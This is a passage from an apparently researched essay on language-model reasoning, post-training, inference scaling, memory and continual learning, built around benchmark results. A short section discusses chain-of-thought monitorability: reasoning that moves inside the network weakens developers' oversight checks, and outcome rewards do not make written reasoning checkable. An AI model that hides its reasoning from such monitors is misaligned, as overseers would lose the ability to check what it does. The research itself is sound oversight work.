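ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes similar problems in 2026. Opus 4.7 adopted a false theory of one game and spent its opening moves on it. In another game, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect that mattered, but it kept returning to other ideas, such as Tetris and Frogger, and never made a plan based on the mirror effect.

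The rewards used for R1-Zero may explain the poor control. An honest "I can't solve this" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, and a model that stops as soon as it has the solution earns nothing extra. Developers could change that, for example by subtracting a little reward for each token or by including impossible puzzles and rewarding the model for recognizing them. Poor control may therefore result from what developers have rewarded so far, so it is weak evidence of a limit on what reasoning training can do. Chollet's concession and the mathematical results of 2026 are already strong evidence against the older claim that these models can only retrieve what they have memorized.

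### Reasoning without writing

Models' immediate answers have also improved, although skeptics who made the System 1 criticism assumed they would stay shallow. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 98.8 percent correctly with thinking and 95.5 percent without. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions but made almost no difference on reading comprehension.

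OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, attributes part of this improvement to the base model. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and some changes in architecture help too. OpenAI studied this because it reads chains of thought to check what its models are doing, and those checks become less informative as more of the reasoning happens inside the network.

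The finding is compatible with the proofs about fixed depth, which don't rule out a network solving ever larger finite problems in a single pass. A model can also do additional serial computation without writing it out in words. A *looped* transformer runs the same layers repeatedly on its own internal state before producing a token. According to results cited in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

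How quickly a model answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it has reasoned. Psychologists found much the same in people, who can sometimes reach logical answers by fast intuition. One model may need a page of working to solve a problem that its successor can solve without any. But if certain conjectures in complexity theory hold, any transformer of fixed depth will still need to write out intermediate steps to track a long enough series of cup swaps.

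## Does post-training create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reasoning training can reinforce only answers that the model itself has produced. If this training only makes a model do reliably what its base model did occasionally, unhobbling can't bring out more than what the model learned from predicting text. If the training can also build abilities that the base model lacks, the limit is much looser, and developers may be able to train a missing component into a model.

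"New ability" can mean several things, as the problem of the discounted coat with tax added shows. A base model that solves such problems one time in four may solve them nine times in ten after training, which makes an existing ability *reliable*. Another model may handle discounts and taxes separately but fail when a problem involves both, until training teaches it to *combine* them. In the strongest sense, a model has *acquired* an ability only if it comes to use a method, such as setting up an equation, that its base model never uses, however many times it tries.

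### What pass@k measures

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* tries. To estimate it, researchers sample *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, a random selection of *k* answers misses every correct one with probability C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). The estimate is therefore

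pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent. Researchers then average this figure over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a base model has a 0.02 chance per try of solving each problem in a test. Its pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@256 is about 99 percent. A trained version has a 0.9 chance per try on 80 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 is 72 percent and its pass@256 is 80 percent. The base model overtakes it at about 80 tries. Training has left the model unable to solve a fifth of the problems, but it is still the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer, because finding a correct answer among the base model's 256 tries requires a verifier.

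A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a model that never solves a problem in testing still has some chance of solving it. If it fails all *n* tries, its true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, or about 0.3 percent for 1,024 tries.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion against versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. The tests ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME, an American school competition. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of tries. On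 Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version with 128 tries per problem.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. In contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought scored well above its base model at every *k*.

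Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a trained model's text has to differ from the base model's. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top-choice token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4 percent of positions and raised the score to 18.4 percent. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced about a third of the gain.

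So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution but often chose the wrong next step at a few important points. With 256 tries, the mixture also solved more problems than the trained model, 67.5 percent compared with 61.4 percent, because it kept more of the base model's variety. This looks very much like training made an existing ability reliable. But the base model could not reliably choose the right steps by itself, since using its own top choice at the same points recovered much less of the gain.

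### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64 percent. A model that could rule out most of the numbers would score higher.

When Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand, they found at least one sound chain of thought from the base model for five out of six AIME problems it rarely solved, compared with four out of six for the trained model. They found the same crossing in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

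*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 tries. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on Minerva. An 8-billion-weight model judged the chains of thought, with some checks by hand, so the result depends on how well that model recognizes sound reasoning.

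They also prove that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more likely on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. This condition is plausible, but it allows much faulty reasoning to survive. In their own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier questions correctly, but a substantial share of its chains of thought still contained errors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding final answers is not enough to make a model's written reasoning checkable, or to make its answers depend on that reasoning.

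Guessing probably explains a good part of the crossing on the AIME. It can't explain the crossing in programming.

### Longer training

Researchers at NVIDIA suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. In their ProRL project, they trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with measures to keep it trying varied solutions. They reported that this expanded what the model could solve. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so it was not a base model.

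Four of the ProRL researchers then helped retest the models with thousands of tries per question. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report that, out of about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model had not and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Most of the gains were outside mathematics. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in 5,000 tries may count as solved in one batch and unsolved in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

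The retest also found large gains in reliability. On one difficult puzzle about colouring a network, ProRL succeeded on 96 percent of first tries and the starting model on 12 percent, yet both reached 100 percent with 2,048 tries. The study's best examples of expansion are three other kinds of puzzle, on which the first version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of tries. On AIME, the starting model scored 93.3 percent and ProRL 83.3 percent with 8,192 tries, but this result is less informative because that many random guesses would solve nearly everything.

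*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on high-school problems that a starting model had failed in 1,024 tries. The two ProRL versions solved 7.8 and 9.6 percent of these. Skywork-OR1, a larger model whose training encouraged more exploration, solved 21 percent of the problems that its own starting model had failed. Even these gains may be partly luck, since the starting model would probably solve a few of the problems if given another 1,024 tries. Two Qwen models trained on a stronger model's chains of thought solved 59 and 66 percent. The training setups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that small models can learn to solve these problems and that reinforcement learning often fails to find the solutions.

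### Combining old skills

Repeated sampling on standard tests is a poor way to study how models combine skills, because nobody knows exactly which skills the base model learned from its training text. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks with separate, known steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models only on single steps in symbol puzzles, some based on a Rubik's cube or a simplified Enigma machine. They then tested the models on problems with two to five steps. The models could now solve 22.6 percent of the problems they had previously failed in all 128 tries, with an average success rate of 60 percent. Their explanation is that errors compound, as in LeCun's formula, so small improvements in each step multiply. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 30 to 70 percent raises its chance of completing five steps from about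 0.24 percent to about 17 percent.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many tries the starting model gets. With a 0.24 percent chance of success per try, it would probably fail 128 times in a row but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000 tries. Training made the whole problem practical to solve by making the steps reliable. In some models, it also worsened performance on a few steps they had already mastered.

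Training a model on individual steps does not always teach it to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to make single changes to stored data, such as inserting or deleting a number in a list. This gave little improvement on problems that required a sequence of changes, while training on whole sequences improved performance on both single changes and sequences. The difference was largest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. On these problems, models trained only on single steps were nearly perfect at those steps, but their accuracy soon fell to almost zero as problems grew longer. If errors on single steps were the only cause of failure, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step would still solve about 82 percent of 20-step problems. Keeping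 track of intermediate results and combining them therefore seems to be a separate skill that models need to practice.

Several other experiments support this. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on three-step problems improved performance on unseen combinations of up to eight steps. From the same starting point, practice on combined steps raised the score by 37.8 points, while practice on single steps raised it by 10.0. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems into pairs for training. A model with 4 billion weights then solved 69 percent of chains of three problems, compared with 40 percent after training on the problems separately. These chains were longer than any in training, so the model had learned more than a fixed pattern. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models learned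 to combine numbers into larger and unfamiliar arithmetic expressions but remained unreliable on expressions with certain shapes.

### Methods the base model never shows

Reinforcement learning has a much weaker record of producing new methods. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some copies learned to work forwards from the start of a calculation, some to work backwards from its result, and some to do both. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, copies that knew both methods learned when to use each and solved at least 95 percent. Copies that knew only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent, and none discovered the other. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, includes some that require a new strategy, and accuracy on these stayed near zero in most cases after training.

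Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation of why studies disagree. They trained very small networks from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each network had seen. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on those problems improved pass@1 but not pass@128. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the network solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on harder ones with up to 20. Problems that were too easy or too hard didn't have this effect. Similarly, a network could learn through reinforcement learning to apply its skills in another setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if about 1 percent of the pre-training text came from that setting, but not if 0.1 percent did.

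This fits DeepSeek's method, in which a model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers earn the same reward. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on subjects that the original training text covers well, so they had little chance of finding new abilities.

The evidence therefore most strongly supports the claim that post-training makes models more reliable at what they can already do. It can also teach them to combine existing skills, though usually only when the training problems require it. In these experiments, reinforcement learning rarely produced a method that the base model never showed, while training small models to imitate a stronger one expanded what they could solve. The base model still limits what unhobbling can achieve, but less tightly than the first results suggested. Developers can train a model on problems it occasionally solves, then move to harder ones as it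 improves, and over many rounds this might take it far from its starting point. None of these experiments tested how far, and none used models with more than 32 billion weights or nearly as much reinforcement learning as the leading companies use.

### Thinking better or thinking longer

Reasoning models also write much more before they answer. Ord's October 2025 essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the benefit of this extra length from the benefit of better reasoning. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes it was built from.

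Ord plots Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it writes and draws a trend line. The line gives the score Sonnet 3.7 would get if it wrote only as much as Sonnet 3.5. The gap between that score and Sonnet 3.5's actual score is the gain from better thinking at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from thinking longer.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
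|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that each source accounted for about half the gain. It treated Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched off as the fixed-length comparison, but Ord points out that this version still wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.5.

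Ord's figures cover only one pair of models, and a straight trend line can't continue indefinitely because scores can't go above 100 percent. Training taught the newer model to make productive use of chains up to 30 times as long, which is itself an improvement in ability, so Sonnet 3.5 might not have made the same gains simply by writing more. However, users have to pay for the extra length with every answer.

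Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to treating every increase in tokens this way. A model writes more when it takes on larger jobs, just as a person would spend more time on them. The essay counts a gain as coming from extra computation only if the model's cost rises relative to the cost of a person doing the same job. This is a good objection to applying Ord's conclusion to agents with ever longer tasks, but it is weaker against his own figures, because both models answered the same test questions.

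### Tasks that a program can't check

Many jobs have no verifier, so it matters whether training on mathematics and code improves performance on other tasks. The evidence is thin. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models trained mainly on mathematics did poorly on programming and logic, while a model trained on several subjects remained competitive on tests outside its training. Broad training therefore seems to transfer better than narrow training, but those tests also had answers that could be scored fairly easily.

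Some researchers have tried to train models to reason without a verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes learning to reason from examples of good answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a related method, rewarding a chain of thought for making a known good answer more probable. This worked slightly better than the usual reward in mathematics, but on long written answers it only matched ordinary imitation, and the models did so by cutting their chains of thought to almost nothing. Efforts to keep the chains long lowered the scores. At least for the small models in that study, training did not produce reasoning that helped with long written answers.

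## Can long context, retrieval and memory files replace learning on the job?

Post-training ends before a model reaches its users, so it can't include what happens in a particular office afterwards. Patel argued in June 2025 that this is why companies struggle to get humanlike work out of language models. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. These short, text-in, text-out jobs should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked with his audience and adjusting. He found no way to give a model that kind of feedback.

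### The saxophone student

Patel thinks that repeatedly rewriting a model's instructions is like teaching the saxophone through written notes, because the model starts each session without having learned from earlier ones. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and trying again. Patel asks readers to imagine a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never practised, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but no set of notes could make that student a saxophonist.

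He did see models learn within a session. When he replaced a bad paragraph with his own version and showed it to the model, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. He doubted that compacting the session into a text summary could preserve it, because he thought the summary would lose too much outside programming. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

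The analogy works best for physical skills. Nobody can write down exactly how to hold the lips on a mouthpiece, but "this client hates exclamation marks" is easy to record. A language model is also more like a professional clarinettist picking up a saxophone than a beginner, and a clarinettist could do a lot with good notes. The model can also receive a full record of earlier attempts along with the teacher's advice.

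In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt also said he thought something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. In 2025 they still couldn't match programmers who had only three hours on a problem, mostly because they were poor agents or got confused.

### How much experience fits in a context window

The simplest substitute for learning is to keep everything in the context window. Epoch AI estimated that, at 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer use. Ten billion tokens would hold about eight months of continuous recording, or more than two and a half years of 40-hour work weeks.

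Text takes much less room. Epoch assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day at work and thinks another 60,000, or roughly 35 million tokens a year. When Epoch made the estimate, context windows had been growing about thirtyfold a year, but the models it tested in August 2026 still had windows of around a million tokens, enough for less than two weeks of work at the same rate.

Supporters of this approach therefore combine the window with files. After each job, the agent writes short notes that stay in the window and a longer account that it can look up later. If half of a million-token window is free for notes and the agent adds 5,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 100 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. People need to change their long-term memory because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. A model's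 window can hold several books, so supporters think most jobs don't require its weights to change between releases.

### What each substitute loses

Keeping the full record in context loses no information, but a model may use a long record badly. Epoch describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business and began to lose large sums well before their context windows were full. It also notes that users often start a new chat because the model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes. Long windows can also be expensive. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens but did not release it because of the cost of running it.

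Retrieval usually picks stored text by how closely it resembles the question, which doesn't show whether the text is still true. In an example from *StaleBench* (2026), a cyclist changes teams, and a question about his current team matches the old and new facts about equally well. Across a set of real facts like this one, retrieval returned the outdated version 53 percent of the time. Sorting the results by date put the newer fact first but still included the old one, and one of the two models tested did worse with both facts than with the original retrieval.

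An outdated fact can mislead a model even when the model also has the current one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 74 questions whose current answers were in the context window, and both models answered all of them correctly. The experimenters then replaced one unrelated memory with an outdated version of the fact. Although the prompt explained which statement was newer, Qwen2.5 answered only 33 questions correctly and Qwen3 answered 65, and in every error the model gave the outdated answer.

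Notes and compaction both require the model to decide what a later session will need. An agent that has just fixed a bug doesn't know whether next week's bug will involve the same file. Compaction adds time pressure, because the window may fill up halfway through a job.

Background consolidation is meant to improve the notes between sessions by having the model reread its records and combine them into general lessons. Epoch calls this an example of "sleep-time compute". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared such lessons with the raw records in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. In a summary of the work, Zhang reports that GPT-5.4 read correct solutions to puzzles from Chollet's ARC-AGI tests and repeatedly rewrote its lessons from them. It then failed 54 percent of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory. Because the solutions were correct,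 the rewriting must have caused the failures. The same records also led to different lessons depending on when the model consolidated them.

A lesson can do harm if an agent applies it too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a rule learned from one kind of bug can end up in the instructions for other kinds, so its method also has the agent decide which tasks should use each rule.

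A model that keeps its lessons in writing can still show something like catastrophic forgetting. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a method that rewrites a model's standing instructions raised Qwen3-8B's performance on financial questions by almost 40 percent. After the method moved on to biology questions, performance on the financial ones fell nearly to where it had started.

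### When memory is worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, worked out when an agent would do better to remember nothing. Suppose retrieval turns up an outdated fact with probability *x*, and the agent follows it with probability *y*. Memory then causes errors in a share *xy* of cases. If current memories help in a share *b* of cases, memory does more harm than good when

*xy* > *b*.

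If *x* and *y* are both one half, for example, memory has to help in more than a quarter of cases to be worth having.

Researchers tested their own memory system, TEPA, in a simulation where an agent learns which tool suits each kind of task, until a hidden change makes the old choices wrong. TEPA files each memory under a subject. When new evidence repeatedly contradicts a memory, TEPA moves it to an archive that ordinary retrieval doesn't search. After the change, an agent using TEPA succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for an agent with no memory and 21 percent for one that kept every memory.

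This simulation used a fixed program in place of a language model, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real agents fail this way. It also used simple rules to determine which memories were about the same subject. That can be the hard part in an office, where an agent has to realize that "Priya has taken over customer payments" makes "ask Tom about refunds" out of date, even though the two notes have no words in common.

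Outdated memory can make real models perform worse than no memory. In a navigation task in *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o reached its goal 28.8 percent of the time with no memory and 14.4 percent of the time when it relied on an outdated memory of the map. With the outdated memory, it also walked into deadly squares far more often. Filtering out the outdated entries before the model read them removed much of the harm.

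### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether agents improve with experience. Each of its six tasks is a long sequence of related problems with a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working through them. Two or three experts in each task's field checked that the task was realistic and that earlier problems would help with later ones.

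| Task | Length | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including ones that are silent at the moment |
| Repairing two software projects | 19 bugs | Where the important code is and how to test it |
| Estimating survival with an invented disease | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival across differently designed studies |
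| Querying an unfamiliar database | 40 questions | What its obscure tables and columns mean; some change halfway through |
| Two-player poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How fast sales of each kind of product grow in each city |

A strong model might do well on these tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system in two ways: *stateful*, with its history carried from one problem to the next, and *stateless*, with a fresh start each time. They measured learning by

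normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless),

where each term is an average reward. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved by using its history.

In the database task, a correct answer earns 1 point minus a fifteenth of a point for each exploratory query. The maximum for 40 questions is therefore 40. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored a total of 8.2 without its history and 22.05 with it. Its normalized gain was (22.05 − 8.2)/(40 − 8.2), or 43.6 percent.

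These are some of the averages across all six tasks. The reward column uses GPT-5.4 without history as a common baseline, so it also reflects how well each system performed overall.

| System | Model | Normalized gain | Normalized reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 (retrieves stored facts) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
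| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| ACE (keeps a playbook of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

The best system left its history in the context window, and even that captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The dedicated memory systems had no reliable advantage over plain context. Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that plain context beats them. This is true of the overall rewards, but Mem0 matched plain context on gain when both used GPT-5.4, and many of the differences are within the margins of error. *SCLATE* (2026) also found, across ten models, that adding a memory system did not reliably beat the memory that the scaffold already had.

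The comparison also favours plain context because the sequences are fairly short, at 12 to 120 problems per task, and memory systems are most useful when the history is too long for the window. Gain can also be high when performance is poor. In the survival task, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of any system, but it started so low that its estimates were still worse than giving every group of patients the study's average.

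In late November 2026, the public leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same twelve systems. Plain context and Claude Code tied for the top recalculated gain, at 24.1 percent. The leaderboard included none of the leading models released since the summer, so its scores probably understate what newer agents can do.

Weak results on some other tests may come from the choice of tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences in which the solution to one task was useful in a later one with ordinary sequences that had no guaranteed connection, using programming, research and language tasks. On the ordinary sequences, memory designs barely differed in their results, since there was often little to carry over, and memory sometimes made performance worse. It was much clearer on the connected sequences which designs helped agents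 learn. *ContinualSkillBench*, which uses 100 connected and increasingly hard tasks in each of five fields, found that working through them in order generally helps, though how much varies widely between models.

### Early beliefs and unused lessons

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback, much as Opus 4.7 did with its false theory of an ARC-AGI-3 game. A long record can make this worse, because the agent rereads its original mistake along with the evidence against it. The database task tests for a related problem by changing some tables and columns after the twentieth question, so what the agent learned about them earlier then causes errors.

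Agents also made the opposite mistake and gave too much weight to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast almost no growth for the next five years. A year later it decided it had underestimated sales and forecast growth of about 16 percent a year. The true growth rate was one of the stable patterns the agent was supposed to learn, and several years of sales data would have been a better guide than one disappointing score.

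Having the right information in memory wasn't enough either. In the survival task, an agent's fifteenth dataset lacked some of the traits it needed for its estimates. Earlier studies had covered those traits, but the agent decided that the groups they defined belonged to some other study and gave the same estimates for all 28 groups. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured this problem. In 55 difficult test cases, the memory system gave the agent the correct, up-to-date fact, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval hardly changed the result.

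Notes can make a strong player worse. In poker, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 hands without memory, 340 with the full record in its context window, and only 115 with its notepad. The opponent's style changed four times, so notes about one style may have misled the model about the next.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests something closer to ordinary practice. An agent plays the opening of an obscure card-based board game ten times. The first eight games are for learning, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two. Compaction happens several times in each game, so the agent has to write down any details it wants to keep.

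To separate learning from skill, Epoch also has each model do a shorter run of only two games, both of which count. The *learning score* is the model's result in the longer run minus its result in the shorter one. In July 2026, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives after ten games than after two, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

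This is good evidence that poor learning from notes was partly a weakness of the models rather than of notes themselves. Epoch changed the test somewhat over those months, but the agents still relied on notes and compaction, and Epoch found that more capable models wrote better notes. The gain of five is the best result from several versions of the test, so it may overstate typical progress.

Overall scores rose too. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch found that leading models scored higher on average than the median person in its study and occasionally matched the best one. Astra used one card to avoid much of the game's planning, as did the best human player, and Epoch has since banned the card. High scores may therefore come from a trick or from general skill, so the learning score is better evidence about the effect of practice.

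An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and mostly recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether models do this by themselves. Epoch also gave agents 18 games instead of 10, but the extra practice made little difference, whereas Patel's editors kept getting better. Epoch dropped the 18-game runs in September.

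More context did not always help in this game. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the limit of the context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the earlier compaction. Some models therefore seem to benefit from having less to read, even if they lose details.

Developers can also train models to use memory better. *SCLATE* reports that a small Qwen model trained inside existing scaffolds and memory systems learned to write fuller notes, and its accuracy on unseen tasks rose by up to 11.8 points. Its success rate at fixing the bugs in SWE-bench Verified also rose by 16.7 points while it read far fewer lines of files, though some of that gain may come from practice at repairing bugs.

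Most of what agents need to learn in these tests is easy to put into words, such as the meaning of a database column or a good opening strategy. Patel's editors developed a sense of what his audience would enjoy, which is harder to describe. His own writing sessions suggest that a model can pick up some of this from examples, so saving the corrected paragraphs might preserve more of it than saving rules. But six months of edits would be far longer than today's context windows, so a scaffold would have to choose which examples to show.

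## Can a model go on learning in its weights while in use?

If a model could learn from Patel's edits by changing its weights, the edits would take up no room in the context window. But the same weights store everything else the model has learned, and new training can damage it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a tiny network gives the number of days a shop's customers have to return an item. For coats it adds the weights *a* and *b*, and for shoes it adds *b* and *c*. With *a* = 10, *b* = 20 and *c* = 0, it correctly gives 30 days for coats and 20 for shoes. The shop then changes the limit for shoes to 14 days. Training on this fact lowers *b* and *c* equally, since both contributed equally to the error, to *b* = 17 and *c* = −3. The answer for shoes is now right, but the answer for coats has fallen to 27. Lowering only *c*, to −6, would have made both answers right, but nothing in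 the new fact favours that solution.

Catastrophic forgetting is the same problem across billions of weights. One protection is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue that the more a model has learned, the more old examples it needs to be retrained on. According to Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, developers with a lot of new data have usually discarded the old network and trained a new one on the old and new data together. This can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

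Smaller adjustments do less damage but also teach less. If training on the shoe rule stopped halfway, the network would answer 17 days for shoes and 28.5 for coats. Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off by teaching 1,000 trivia facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights. These are their results when they trained all the weights in the ordinary way with the simplest training algorithm. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's answers match the right ones.

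| Learning rate (scales each adjustment) | Score on the new facts | Score on other general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Forgetting may be less of a problem in larger models. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a post on a research blog, points out that developers already train language models in several different stages, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. New training interferes less with old knowledge in larger networks, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. Some knowledge that seems forgotten also remains in the network, and a little retraining can recover it.

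### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues tried to find the equivalent of *c* in the shoe example. They replaced one layer in the middle of their model with a *memory layer*, a pool of a million slots that hold trainable numbers. Each token uses at most 128 of them. When a new fact arrives, the training program scores each slot by

(share of the new fact's slot uses) × log((*N* + 1)/(*m* + 1)),

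where *N* is the number of batches of ordinary text in a background sample, here 1,000, and *m* is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that every background batch used scores zero, however much the new fact relies on it. The program changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

Learning the 1,000 facts this way lowered the model's score on other general knowledge by 11 percent. Training all the weights until the model had learned the new facts equally well lowered that score by 89 percent. Low-rank finetuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, lowered it by 71 percent. The sparse method used a different training algorithm from the other two, but it also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

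This greatly reduces forgetting, but only for facts, which retrieval can usually supply anyway. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would like agents to get better at programming through experience, but they did not test that. Most existing models also have no memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to already trained models and again found little forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

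### Learning from a better-informed copy

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use in-context learning to determine how a model's weights should change. Their method runs two copies of the model. The "teacher" is given a question and an expert's answer, while the "student" is given only the question. The student writes its own answer, and at each token the training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In time the student answers as though it had been given the expert's answer too.

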